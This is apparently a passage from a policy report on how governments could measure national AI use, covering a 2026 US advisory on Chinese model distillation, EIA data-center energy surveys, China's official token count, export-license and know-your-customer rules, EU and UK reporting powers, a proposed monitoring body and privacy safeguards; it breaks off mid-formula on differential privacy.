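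Insiders face greater risks abroad. An engineer in China who told a US agency what a data center was doing could face prosecution, and American employment law would not protect them. Companies and governments can also limit what any one person knows by keeping projects small and secret. A lack of reports is therefore weak evidence that nothing is happening.

### The US advisory on distillation

Intelligence agencies can combine all these sources with others they don't disclose. In September 2026, three US agencies used this kind of evidence to accuse Chinese companies of distillation, which means training one AI model on another's outputs. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) alleges that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from American models since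 at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness", and that distillation was the core of their development strategy. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the advisory offers no direct evidence that the Chinese government directed or coordinated the campaigns.

According to the agencies, the companies shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers and sent requests through cloud providers and resellers that removed information about the user. They also used a gray market of proxies called "transfer stations" to get around American companies' geographic restrictions. If that is right, the American companies' statistics on use by country are also less reliable, because some users in China will appear to be elsewhere.

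The agencies specify which models each company allegedly used and what skills it copied, but they provide no account records, traffic logs or examples of the copied text. They also say that DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, months after the first versions of R1 and V3. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models or made a mistake.

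SecureWorld reports that the advisory also describes groups of accounts with similar registration and payment details, and says that MiniMax redirected its requests to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. Such details would normally come from an AI company's logs, so the advisory may depend heavily on the companies' cooperation, even though a government published it.

Anthropic's earlier accusations show why outsiders would struggle to detect the activity. The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude* describes a letter in which the company reported nearly 29 million exchanges through nearly 25,000 fraudulent accounts between April and June. That is about 1,160 exchanges per account, or roughly 13 a day if the accounts were active for all three months, and a busy office worker could send as many. The pattern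 becomes suspicious only when someone links the accounts, and the company has the records to do that.

Published research is evidence anyone can check. Reuters reporters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, recruitment notices and other documents for *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), carried by AsiaOne. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and turning them into 10,750 training examples for an Alibaba model. Alibaba's own researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material in other languages. The Jamestown Foundation, a US research organization, found similar evidence in dozens of Chinese papers. Toner (2026), a researcher and former OpenAI board member, told the US Senate in April that there was strong evidence of distillation by Chinese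 companies. The papers confirm that the practice exists, but not the scale or the fraudulent accounts that the agencies allege.

The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that none of the six companies responded to requests for comment. China's Ministry of Commerce rejects the allegations in *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026), saying they have no factual or legal basis. It also defends distillation as a normal method that American companies use on Chinese models, and threatens countermeasures if the United States acts against Chinese companies. In ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026), a foreign ministry spokesperson attributes China's progress to its own technological strength.

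The two governments had already discussed the issue in Chengdu in July. AsiaOne reports that Chinese officials said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no firm commitments. A US official told Reuters that Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Counting copied tokens wouldn't settle that disagreement, because the count doesn't measure how much the copied answers improved the models.

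## Legal powers to compel reporting

The US agencies that accused Chinese companies of distillation probably relied on records that AI companies chose to share. A law can make such sharing compulsory, and governments could apply three existing kinds of legal power to AI.

In a statistical survey, a government office asks a whole industry, or a sample of it, the same questions and publishes only totals. Under regulatory reporting, specified kinds of companies must report to the authority that supervises them, which can act against a company based on what it reports. A license condition requires a company to provide information in return for permission to do something, such as export chips.

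| | Statistical survey | Regulatory reporting | License condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | UK business statistics laws | EU AI Act | US export licenses for AI chips |
| Who must report | Businesses that the statistics office selects | Developers of general-purpose AI models | Companies that want to sell certain chips to China |
| What they report | Answers to questions, or data they already hold | Technical documentation, serious incidents, other information needed to check compliance | Shipments, chip specifications, companies that will rent the chips |
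| Who receives it | The national statistics office | The European Commission | The US Commerce Department |
| Penalty for refusing | A fine | A fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | The government will probably refuse the license |

A regulator gets information about individual companies, but they know it may use that information against them, which gives them a reason to distort their answers. They have less reason to distort their answers to a statistics office, which can fine them for not answering but not for what the answers reveal.

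### The US attempts to survey data centers

The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the statistical agency of the US Department of Energy, has tried since 2024 to measure how much electricity the computing industry uses. Its experience shows how long compulsory reporting can take even when the legal power already exists.

That power dates from the oil crisis. *Information Is Power* (Maksimov, 2026) recounts that during the 1973 embargo, the government depended on voluntary reports from energy companies and could not say how bad the shortage was. Some citizens doubted that there was a shortage. The Federal Energy Administration Act of 1974 requires any business engaged in "major energy consumption" to provide the data that EIA orders, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026). The law covers more than oil companies and power plants. For example, EIA's list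 of survey forms includes a mandatory standby survey of factories that burn coal.

In January 2024, EIA used this power on cryptocurrency miners, which run large numbers of computers to earn Bitcoin and similar currencies. EIA estimated that the miners used between 0.6% and 2.3% of the country's electricity. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, an agency normally has to invite public comment and get approval from the White House budget office before sending out a survey. EIA asked for emergency approval instead, arguing that a rising Bitcoin price and a cold snap could together strain the power supply, and the budget office granted it within days. EIA then sent its form to 82 companies, with responses due on February 23 and then at the end of each month.

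The mining company Riot Platforms and an industry association, the Texas Blockchain Council, sued on February 22. They objected to the cost of answering so quickly under threat of prosecution or fines, and to disclosing confidential information (Rowe, *Texas Bitcoin miner sues feds over energy survey*, 2024). They also disputed that there was an emergency, saying that miners are among the first to cut power use in a cold snap. The next day, a judge suspended the survey for the plaintiffs and their members. In a settlement on March 1, EIA agreed to destroy the answers it had received and to follow the ordinary procedure for any similar survey (Baker McKenzie, *To End a Lawsuit, Department of Energy Agrees to Halt Its Survey*, 2024).

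Skipping the usual process left EIA with no data, and the case ended before any court decided whether EIA could demand it. The plaintiffs' lawyer told Rowe that Riot would welcome a survey that went through that process, which might take more than a year. Michael Gerrard, a professor of energy regulation at Columbia University, saw a reason to hurry, because miners that had already built their sites would want to keep running them.

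The agency moved more cautiously with data centers. On March 25, 2026, EIA (2026) announced three voluntary pilot studies and said it had identified 196 companies to approach. It used web questionnaires in Texas and Washington state and interviews in Northern Virginia and Washington, DC. It asked each company about at least one of its data centers in the region, so a company with 20 sites could answer for one. EIA's head, Tristan Abbey, told the Reuters reporter Kearney that the pilots would produce a "patchwork quilt" of knowledge on which to base a full survey.

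The questions covered annual electricity use, on-site generators, cooling, servers and the age and size of the building. No company had to answer all of them. In an April letter to Warren, EIA (2026) said its fast-track approval allowed only voluntary surveys. It planned a second round in at least three more states by September 30, after which it would "develop a mandatory survey(s)". *Warren, Hawley Secure Mandatory Energy Use Reporting Requirements for Data Centers* (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026) presented this as a success for Warren and her fellow senator Josh Hawley, although the letter described only a current plan and gave no date for the mandatory survey.

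On November 27, EIA proposed an annual Data Center Energy Consumption Survey (Form EIA-872), which would cover every US data center designed for at least 1 MW of IT power. According to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026), the agency expects 1,400 respondents and wants to start in 2027 with questions about the previous year. The public can comment until January 26, 2027, and the budget office still has to approve the form. Voltgrid News notes that the proposal doesn't list the questions or specify whether companies must answer, so the mandatory survey that the senators announced in April is still not certain.

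The form covers separate buildings and marked-off areas inside other buildings, as long as they mainly house computing equipment. A campus whose buildings share power and cooling also counts, according to 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. If one company reports a campus as a single site and another reports each building, a count of data centers will mean little, although the total electricity use can still be right.

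### What electricity reports would show about AI

The survey would replace estimates with measurements. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) estimates that data centers could use 11.8% of US electricity by 2030, with scenarios from 9.5% to 15.3%. Its model starts from shipments of computing equipment and uses an assumed power draw for each device. Company reports are a poor substitute for measurements. Maksimov cites a 2024 study of 13 large operators, which found that only Google disclosed the electricity used by its AI hardware. Most of the biggest cloud companies publish one figure for the whole organization, so Amazon's could include its warehouses and grocery stores.

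EIA may soon have a second source to compare with data centers' own reports. 商傳媒 reports that on December 1, 2026, Congress passed a bill that would have EIA add computing sites to Form 861, its annual survey of electricity companies. *5 Things You Didn't Know About BAAJA and Data Centers* (Vincent, 2026) calls the bill the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act. Federal energy regulators have also approved a requirement for utilities in the large eastern grid run by PJM to list customers that draw 50 MW or more. If a data center reported using 300 gigawatt-hours a year and its utility reported selling it 500, EIA would know to ask about the difference. The comparison would be harder for a site with its own gas turbines.

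Electricity consumption is still not a direct measure of AI use. Warren and Hawley asked EIA to separate AI servers from ordinary cloud computing, and Maksimov wants operators to report training and inference separately. Those breakdowns would show how much of a site's work serves users, which is one of the numbers missing from satellite estimates. But a company that only leases out the building may not know what its tenants use their servers for, so EIA would have to question the tenants as well.

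Even if a government knew exactly how much electricity a data center used for inference, it could only roughly estimate how many queries the data center had answered. Maksimov notes that published estimates of the electricity needed for one chatbot query range from 0.24 to 3 watt-hours. A data center that used one gigawatt-hour for inference could therefore have answered anywhere from 330 million to 4.2 billion queries. To get a more precise count, a government would have to ask for the number of queries or tokens directly.

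### China's official token count

China's government already publishes a national token count. In March 2026, the head of its National Data Administration, Liu Liehong, introduced an official Chinese word for "token" and called tokens the unit in which supply and demand for AI are settled. His agency put daily use at 140 trillion tokens, up from 100 billion at the start of 2024, according to *Blazing hot IPOs, an AI agent craze, and a new word* (Gordon, 2026). A deputy head of the National Bureau of Statistics later told a government briefing that the daily average had exceeded 140 trillion in March, TechNode reported.

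That is a 1,400-fold increase in a little over two years, or a doubling every two and a half months on average. Growth has slowed since. The statistics bureau said the March figure was more than 40% above the level at the end of 2025, and at that rate the count would double in about six months.

It is much less clear what the number measures. China's Statistics Law requires companies to answer official surveys truthfully, but neither Gordon nor TechNode says whether the count comes from such a survey, voluntary reports or an estimate. They also don't say which companies it covers. The two agencies' figures agree, but this is weak confirmation because both may have used the same source.

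Dividing the total by China's population of about 1.4 billion gives 100,000 tokens per person per day. At the usual conversion for English, that is 75,000 words, roughly the length of a novel. People can't read and write nearly that much, so most of the tokens must come from software. An agent that rereads a 50,000-token file 20 times may add a million tokens to the count while doing one small job for one person.

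A statistician would want answers to several questions before comparing the figure with another country's:

- Does it include the text that users send, or only the text that models produce?
- Does it include companies' own internal use, such as generating material to train new models?
- Does it include foreign customers? MiniMax, for instance, earned 70% of its 2025 revenue outside China.
- Does it include people in China who use American models through proxies, or firms that run open-weight models on their own machines?

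An outsider can check only whether the total is physically possible. A total of 140 trillion tokens a day is about 580 tokens a second for each of the roughly 2.8 million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk estimates Chinese companies can use. Whether the chips could handle that rate depends on the size of the models and how much capacity is free for inference. The calculation might expose a total that was a hundred times too high, but not one that was double the true number.

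Despite these problems, the Chinese figure shows that a government can treat tokens as an economic statistic, like electricity or freight. Other governments that copied the idea would need to publish the definition along with the number. The most useful version would count input and output tokens separately and split the total by the customer's industry.

### Know-your-customer checks and export licenses

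A model host has to know who its customers are to break down token use by industry. Banks already have to establish who opens an account and why, and a know-your-customer rule for cloud providers would work the same way. The provider would record each customer's legal name, owners, location and purpose. If it also recorded the customer's industry code, it could report token use by industry without reading any prompts.

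Suppose a host processes 200 billion tokens a month for hospitals and 300 billion for software companies. The hospital figure is useful as it stands, but the software figure doesn't show who is using the AI, because those companies may be passing on requests from recruiters, schools or more hospitals. The host would have to ask them, and any resellers it supplies, who their users are, and they might not want to say.

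In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those that trained large AI models that could be used in cyberattacks. Know-your-customer duties have since entered US rules through export licenses. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), from the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, took effect on January 15, 2026. It allows case-by-case review of sales of the H200 and similar chips to China only for exporters that provide a good deal of information. The bureau expects to refuse the rest.

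The exporter must report how many of the chips it has shipped to customers in the United States, and show that the total computing power of the chips it sends to China will not exceed half that of its US shipments. An independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment to confirm the chips' specifications. The exporter must also describe how the buyer checks its own customers, and list any companies that will rent the chips remotely and are located or headquartered in China or several other places, including Russia and Iran.

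Nearly every customer of a data center in China would be Chinese, so this amounts to a list of everyone who plans to rent the chips. The US government could get such a list from few other sources. But it covers customers who rent computing power, not the people who use a chatbot that runs on it. It names intended customers at the time of the application, and the rule doesn't require regular reports of what they actually use.

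The information also reaches the bureau indirectly, from the Chinese buyer through the American exporter, and both companies want the sale to go through. The bureau says it will routinely check the exporters' statements by any method it considers appropriate. A laboratory in the United States can test a chip, but checking a customer list in Inner Mongolia would be difficult without China's help. If the two companies decide the terms are too demanding, no one applies and the government learns nothing.

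The January rule does little about the chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries, but a further rule took effect on November 19, 2026. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes license requirements for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. To find out whether it needs a license, a data center operator in Malaysia would have to calculate how much of its capacity goes to customers with Chinese owners. Many operators may never have calculated that figure, and a government can ask for it once they have.

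### EU and UK powers

The EU AI Act gives the European Commission the broadest power to question AI companies directly. Developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, including how much computing power they used for training. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations could pose risks to society as a whole. Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks when a model passes this threshold or is certain to pass it, and they must report serious incidents for such models. The Commission can request the documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to fine companies that refuse or give misleading answers.

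Most of this concerns how companies build and test models. Usage matters mainly when the Commission decides whether to add a model below the threshold to the stricter category. The criteria include the number of registered users, and the law presumes a high impact on the EU market once a model has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. So the Commission has a reason to find out how many customers a model has. Asking every developer for monthly reports on what those customers do would be harder to justify, because the act lets the Commission request information for compliance purposes, not to compile statistics.

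The Digital Services Act, an older EU law, already requires online platforms and search engines to publish their average number of monthly EU users every six months. OpenAI publishes a figure for ChatGPT's search feature under this rule. The figure leaves out people who use ChatGPT without searching the web, but OpenAI has to keep publishing it, whereas it can stop publishing its voluntary statistics at any time.

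The UK's powers are better suited to measuring use. Under the Statistics of Trade Act 1947, the government can require businesses to answer statistical surveys and those that don't can be fined up to £2,500. The fine is trivial for an AI company, though few would want to be prosecuted. The Digital Economy Act 2017 added a power to demand information that businesses already hold, except from small firms. A statistician could use it to request monthly token totals by customer industry from the large hosts, without showing that anyone had broken a rule.

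The power to compel reporting covers only records that exist, and a host may not know which industries its customers work in. A know-your-customer rule could require hosts to collect that information, so statisticians and regulators have a reason to plan their requests together.

### The 2023 US order and the 2026 White House commitment

The United States briefly had a reporting system for advanced AI. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to require reports from companies training models with more than 10²⁶ operations. They had to describe their training plans, how they protected the finished model and how it performed in safety tests. Companies with computing clusters capable of at least 10²⁰ operations a second, about 50,000 H100s at their maximum 8-bit speed, had to report where the clusters were and how powerful they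 were.

The order would have given the government a partial list of the country's largest AI data centers. Researchers now compile such a list from satellite images and permits. The order did not cover how many people used the models or for what. President Trump rescinded it on January 20, 2025. EIA's power is harder to revoke because that would take an act of Congress.

On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House. They promised internal controls to monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, independent audits, and a board-level committee to review progress (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Trump called the agreement "morally binding," but the White House announced no means of enforcement. Meta's chief executive,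 Mark Zuckerberg, called it a start.

As Duball describes it, the commitment sends information to auditors and company boards, not to a government office, and doesn't cover usage data. A company that breaks it risks only embarrassment. The commitment could still help a government indirectly, because a company that monitors its models closely will have better records to hand over if a law later requires them.

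California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires the largest developers to send state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. The summaries are due every three months by default, and a violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million. The summaries cover risk rather than the amount of use, but they are among the few legally required reports on models that a company may be running only for its own staff.

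### Objections to compulsory reporting

Companies complain first about cost. EIA estimates that its data center survey would take 12,200 hours a year and cost respondents about $1.16 million, or roughly nine hours and $830 each. That is negligible for a company that runs a 1 MW data center. Official estimates can be too low, though. The Bureau of Industry and Security calculated that 100 extra license applications a year would add 28.3 hours of paperwork, or 17 minutes per application. An exporter would struggle to get a customer list from a Chinese data center in that time.

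The cost of reporting usage depends on what the government asks for. Hosts bill by the token, so a monthly total should take little more than a database query. A breakdown by occupation would cost more, because the host would have to guess users' occupations from their conversations. A government can keep costs down by asking only for data that companies already record and by exempting small companies.

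Trade secrets are a more serious concern, especially in small markets. If a country has only two hosts and the statistics office publishes their combined total, each can subtract its own figure to learn the other's. Statistics offices deal with this in other industries by merging categories or withholding a number. EIA would likewise publish only aggregates, under a 2018 confidentiality law. Warren and Hawley had recommended making the information public, arguing that communities are otherwise "operating in the dark" about the data centers near them. Both aims are reasonable, but a company is more likely to answer frankly if its competitors won't see the answer. Confidential data could still leak from inside the government, which is one reason to collect totals rather than customer records.

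Reporting laws can also reach foreign companies that want local customers. The EU AI Act applies to any developer that puts a model on the EU market, wherever it is based, and most developers outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it. A developer with no staff, property or paying customers in Europe may still ignore a request. In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority asked the Chinese developer DeepSeek what personal data its chatbot collected. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority then ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. A government can punish a company this way, but it still doesn't get the information, and people who keep using the service through a proxy become harder to count.

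Self-hosted models are the hardest case, because there is no separate host to question. The 1 MW threshold in EIA's survey is enough to power nearly 700 H100s and their supporting equipment. A firm that runs an open-weight model on one server with eight H100s needs about 12 kilowatts, a little over 1% of the threshold. EIA could lower the threshold, but it would have to survey a vast number of ordinary server rooms to find a few that run AI.

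A better approach is to use a mandatory business survey to ask firms whether they run AI models on their own equipment and roughly how many chips they use. Most firms have no reason to lie about this, but fraudsters using downloaded models do, and they won't respond to the survey.

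## The public body that would collect and combine the data

No single source shows how much a country uses AI and for what, and the sources seldom use the same definitions. Someone has to collect the data, reconcile it and get the results to officials before they make decisions. The best-known plan for a public body to do this was published before ChatGPT was released.

### The 2021 proposal

Whittlestone and Clark (2021), in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, proposed that governments build a permanent capacity to measure AI and its effects. Whittlestone was then a researcher at Cambridge, and Clark worked at Anthropic. They thought governments relied too much on calling in experts after something had surprised them.

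Measurement reduces uncertainty about something, and monitoring repeats the measurement over time. For example, a government could count the AI systems in its country's hospitals, and repeating the count every quarter would show whether hospitals were becoming dependent on AI. The government would set the goals and own the combined datasets and search tools, but it could pay universities or companies to do some of the work.

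Whittlestone and Clark recommend starting with small pilots that answer a question some department already has, such as how AI is changing jobs. They warn that a government may otherwise fund a measurement body that has no connection to policymakers. They propose no budget and don't choose among their options for who would do the work, which range from existing teams with extra money to a new department.

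According to a footnote, governments would study only what is commercially available and seek no more access than an ordinary customer gets. An official could therefore buy a CV-screening tool and test whether it treats some names worse than others, but couldn't find out how many employers use it, because customers can't see one another's accounts.

This limit suits product testing, which is much of what the proposal covers, but it would rule out most compelled reporting of usage data. Its stated purpose is to keep governments away from companies' intellectual property, and a monthly token total reveals little of that. The proposal also lets companies share confidential information about security threats. A government could respect the limit's purpose by asking for usage totals but not for details of how the models are designed.

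### Newer proposals from economists

Three proposals from 2025 and 2026 would all involve AI companies' data, but they differ on what the government should see.

Coyle and Poquiz want official statistics to record tasks and time as well as jobs. For example, a newspaper might replace junior reporters with AI and have its editors check the drafts. The editors would keep their job title, so employment statistics would miss the change in their work, but a time-use survey could show that they now spend their mornings checking AI text. Coyle and Poquiz also recommend partnerships in which technology companies share anonymized data with statistical offices, and warn that these will fail unless the public trusts the offices to protect the data.

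*Measuring the Economic Effects of AI* (Goldschlag, 2026), written for the Economic Innovation Group, a US think tank, makes eleven recommendations. Most of them extend existing surveys and records. One is for AI companies to share information about their business customers with the statistical office, which would match it to its own business records, as US agencies already do with companies that hold patents. This would make it easier to break down AI use by industry. For example, if a clinic had bought two billion tokens, the office could add them to the total for health care.

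Brookings' *Counting AI*, by the economists Christos Makridis and Erik Brynjolfsson, proposes a "Generative AI Intensity Index" that would track use by industry and region. AI companies would supply the data, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would write the technical standards, and a task force of several agencies would oversee the work. The index would convert text, images and other output into a common unit, but the proposal doesn't specify a conversion rate. An advertising agency that makes 10,000 images a month would be counted as using 10 million tokens if each image counts as 1,000 tokens, or 50 million if each counts as 5,000.

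The two American plans differ on whether the government would see customer names. Under the Brookings plan, companies would add up and anonymize their data before sharing it, so the government would never learn who the customers were. But the companies would then have to sort customers by industry themselves, and Goldschlag doubts that they have the information to do so. Matching customers by name would produce better statistics, but the government would hold a list of who buys AI. That tradeoff seems acceptable for data on businesses, because companies could provide the list without sharing prompts or information about individual employees. For consumers, companies should share only totals.

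US lawmakers have so far concentrated on employment. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Improving Federal Survey Data Collection on AI's Workforce Impacts*, Congress directed the Bureau of Labor Statistics in the 2026 budget to track the jobs that AI creates, eliminates and displaces. A House committee approved a more detailed bill, the AWARE Act, on June 25, 2026. The bill would require the bureau to start collecting data within 18 months of enactment, according to the CHRO Association's *Newly Introduced Bill Would Expand Data Collection on AI Job Impacts*.

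### What the body would need and what it would cost

Canada started a program at the end of 2025 that combines surveys with administrative records, according to Statistics Canada's *TechStat* (2026). It covers AI use by businesses, the public, workers and the federal government, and connects this use to productivity. *Budget 2025*, by the Canadian public sector union CUPE, puts the funding at C$25 million over six years, with C$4.5 million a year for the program's continuing work. The C$25 million averages about C$4.2 million a year, or roughly ten cents per Canadian. However, The Dais' *Reflections on Canada's 2025 Federal Budget* notes that this money is redirected from within Statistics Canada, so other work there may suffer.

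Britain spends far more on its AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. The institute has over 100 technical staff, and in October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million, according to *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* in Hürriyet Daily News. Counting users and data centers requires much less computing than testing models, so Canada's budget is the better guide to what the new body would cost.

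As a rough estimate based on US figures, a unit of 30 statisticians, engineers, image analysts and lawyers would cost $8.1 million a year, since the Congressional Budget Office (2024) put the cost of one additional NIST employee at $270,000 a year. Satellite images of 100 data centers four times a year, at $2,000 per image, would add $800,000. The unit would also have to pay for web traffic data, survey interviews and secure computers, but even if those doubled the total, it would cost under $20 million a year.

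Common definitions are inexpensive but very important. Goldschlag found estimates of the share of US businesses using AI in 2025 that ranged from 9% to 78%. The Census Bureau's figure from before it broadened its question was near the low end. The highest estimate came from a survey of executives that also covered technologies such as robots and self-driving vehicles. The new body would have to publish definitions of a "user" and a "data center", and give each company and site an identification number so that analysts don't count it twice.

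The body would also need an archive. Brookings' *A Framework for Evaluating Innovation in Federal Economic Statistics* lists archiving among the gaps that statistical agencies need to fill. If the body replaces its AI-text detector in 2028, for example, it would have to run both versions on the same archived text to tell a real increase from a change in the software.

The body would have to keep donated conversations and customer lists on isolated computers and store names separately from answers. Analysts could run calculations on those computers but take out only totals that a colleague had checked. The system would log every search so that an auditor could see whether an employee had looked up a neighbor.

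Finally, each regular report needs a reader who has to act on it. An energy ministry might need an estimate of data centers' electricity demand every March, before it approves the grid plan. A report that arrives in May would be much less useful, even if it were more accurate.

### Which institution should run it

| Possible home | Legal powers | Public trust | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical office | Can often compel answers, but can't punish anyone for what they reveal | Has the strongest claim to it, if the law forbids other uses of the data | Publishes totals and protects individual answers |
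| AI safety institute | Usually depends on companies' cooperation | Depends on its independence from companies and ministers | Publishes some research and keeps companies' secrets |
| Regulator | Can demand records and impose fines | People may welcome enforcement, but companies answer cautiously | Can publish its findings, apart from trade secrets |
| Intelligence agency | Has broad powers abroad and tighter limits at home | Weakest for data on its own citizens | Hides its sources and often its conclusions |

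An AI safety institute has the best technical staff for the job but usually lacks the necessary powers. When a member of parliament asked in July 2025 whether the UK institute would get them, the minister Feryal Clark replied that existing regulators were best placed to oversee most AI systems (Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025)). In a later House of Lords exchange, a peer called voluntary cooperation "wholly insufficient" and asked for a power to delay or prevent the launch of dangerous models (Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*). Even that power wouldn't entitle the institute to usage records. If the institute demanded them, companies might become less willing to give it early access to their models.

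The UK institute has a short route to decision-makers. Computer Weekly reports that it will become part of the prime minister's office. But the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee complained that it had asked the institute for a meeting in July and waited almost two months for a reply. A body that holds data on the public should answer to parliament as well as to the prime minister.

Statistical offices have the most suitable legal powers, but some have been weakened. ThinkTankWeekly's *Understanding the risks to economic statistics* (2026) summarizes warnings from a Brookings project about underfunding, staff cuts, falling response rates and political interference at US agencies. Trust in government to regulate AI is also low. At the event recorded in Brookings' *Closing the Data Gap for AI Policy* (2026), the head of Stanford's AI Index said about 31% of Americans trusted their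 government to do so. People may trust a statistical office more than a regulator, but the figure suggests a new monitoring body would face suspicion.

The MIT Press Reader's *America's Workforce Desperately Needs a Data Overhaul* proposes an independent, nonpartisan center that would hold workforce data securely. The center would be more independent of ministers and the police, but it couldn't compel companies to report unless a law gave it that power.

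Dividing the work is probably best. The statistical office would hold domestic records, the AI institute would build and test detectors, and the intelligence agency would study data centers abroad. A small central team would combine their totals and brief ministers, much like the network that Whittlestone and Clark describe. The intelligence agency could send the team its estimate of another country's computing capacity but would have no access to the statistical office's records.

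### Estimating what every source has missed

Combining sources also makes it possible to estimate how much all of them have missed. Suppose that one team finds 60 data centers in satellite images and another finds 50 in permit records, and that 30 sites are on both lists. The satellite team has found 30 of the permit team's 50 sites, or 60%. If it has also found 60% of all the data centers in the country, its 60 sites imply a total of 100:

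estimated total = sites on list 1 × sites on list 2 ÷ sites on both = 60 × 50 ÷ 30 = 100

The two lists contain 80 different sites (60 + 50 − 30), so about 20 are on neither. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake this way, by marking one catch, releasing it and counting the marked fish in the next. Census offices use the same method to estimate how many people they missed.

The formula assumes that a site on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. That is unrealistic for data centers, because a huge campus is easy to see from space and also generates a lot of paperwork. Suppose the country really has 200 data centers, of which 40 are large:

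| | Real number | On the satellite list | On the permit list | On both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large sites | 40 | 36 | 30 | 27 |
| Small sites | 160 | 24 | 20 | 3 |
| All sites | 200 | 60 | 50 | 30 |

The bottom row has the same 60, 50 and 30 as before, so the formula again gives 100, half the real number. The satellite team found 90% of the large sites but only 15% of the small ones. Most sites on the permit list are large, so comparing the lists makes the satellite team look much more thorough than it is.

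Analysts can reduce this error by applying the formula to each size separately. For large sites it gives 36 × 30 ÷ 27, or 40, and for small sites 24 × 20 ÷ 3, or 160. But the estimate for small sites depends on the three that appear on both lists. If by chance only two had appeared on both, the estimate would have been 240.

The estimated total will also be too low if one list includes entries copied from the other. Epoch AI's analysts find some sites through other databases, so comparing their list with one of those databases would show too much overlap. Poor record-keeping can make the estimate too high. For example, analysts may fail to match two entries for the same site if one list names it after its owner and the other after the nearest town.

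A random search avoids much of the bias toward conspicuous sites. A government could select 500 random electricity connections above 1 MW in its own country and find out what each one powers. A data center in a plain warehouse would be as likely to enter the sample as a famous campus, but the sample would miss sites that generate all their own electricity. Abroad, analysts could examine every large building in randomly chosen industrial areas, but they would miss any data center they couldn't recognize from above. Calculations based on lists can't count sites that have no chance of appearing on any of them.

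### The civil liberties case against monitoring

People tell chatbots things they might not tell a doctor. If they think the government may be watching, some will stop asking about an addiction, an abortion or an immigration problem. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney found this kind of chilling effect on Wikipedia, where views of articles on terrorism-related subjects, which were legal to read, fell after the revelations about US internet surveillance in June 2013. Fear of monitoring would also make AI statistics less accurate, because the most worried users could move to proxies or run open-weight models at home.

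A search of conversations for misuse would mostly flag innocent people. Suppose 100 of a chatbot's 10 million users are planning a fraud. Software that detects 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else would flag 90 fraudsters and about 10,000 innocent people. Someone would have to read all their conversations to tell them apart.

Governments can also find new uses for data they have already collected. People answered the 1940 US census under a promise of confidentiality. During the Second World War, Congress weakened that protection, and in 1943 the Census Bureau gave the Treasury Department the names and addresses of people of Japanese ancestry in the Washington, DC, area. An office that collected chatbot data to study employment could face similar requests from the police or immigration authorities.

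US law gives only partial protection. Courts have traditionally held that people lose much of their constitutional privacy in records they hand to a company. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court made an exception for phone location history, which police now generally need a warrant to get. A chatbot history can be even more revealing, so the same argument could apply. The USA FREEDOM Act of 2015 ended the National Security Agency's bulk collection of Americans' phone records. But agencies can sometimes avoid such limits by buying data. In 2021, the Defense Intelligence Agency acknowledged that it had bought phone location data from brokers and searched it without a warrant. Market research companies now sell chatbot conversations too.

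EU law is stricter about bulk data. In 2014, the EU's Court of Justice struck down a directive that required phone and internet companies to keep records of everyone's communications. In 2020, it allowed governments to order companies to keep such records generally, but only for a limited time and in response to a serious threat to national security. An order for every model host to keep all prompts for a year would probably face a similar challenge. A request for monthly token totals by industry would raise far fewer objections because it doesn't require personal data.

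### Safeguards

The simplest safeguard is a minimum group size, such as publishing no figure that covers fewer than ten people or companies. This protects small groups but leaves gaps in the published data. Goldschlag reports that confidentiality rules remove about 28% of the state-level figures from the Census Bureau's biweekly business survey.

It also fails when someone can subtract one table from another. Suppose an office reports that 57 people in a county use a companion chatbot, and another table lists 54 users outside the county's one village. Both figures are well above ten, but subtracting them shows that three villagers use it.

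Differential privacy prevents this by adding random noise to every published figure. For a count, the standard method is:

published count = true count + noise, where the noise follows a Laplace distribution with scale b = Δ ÷ ε

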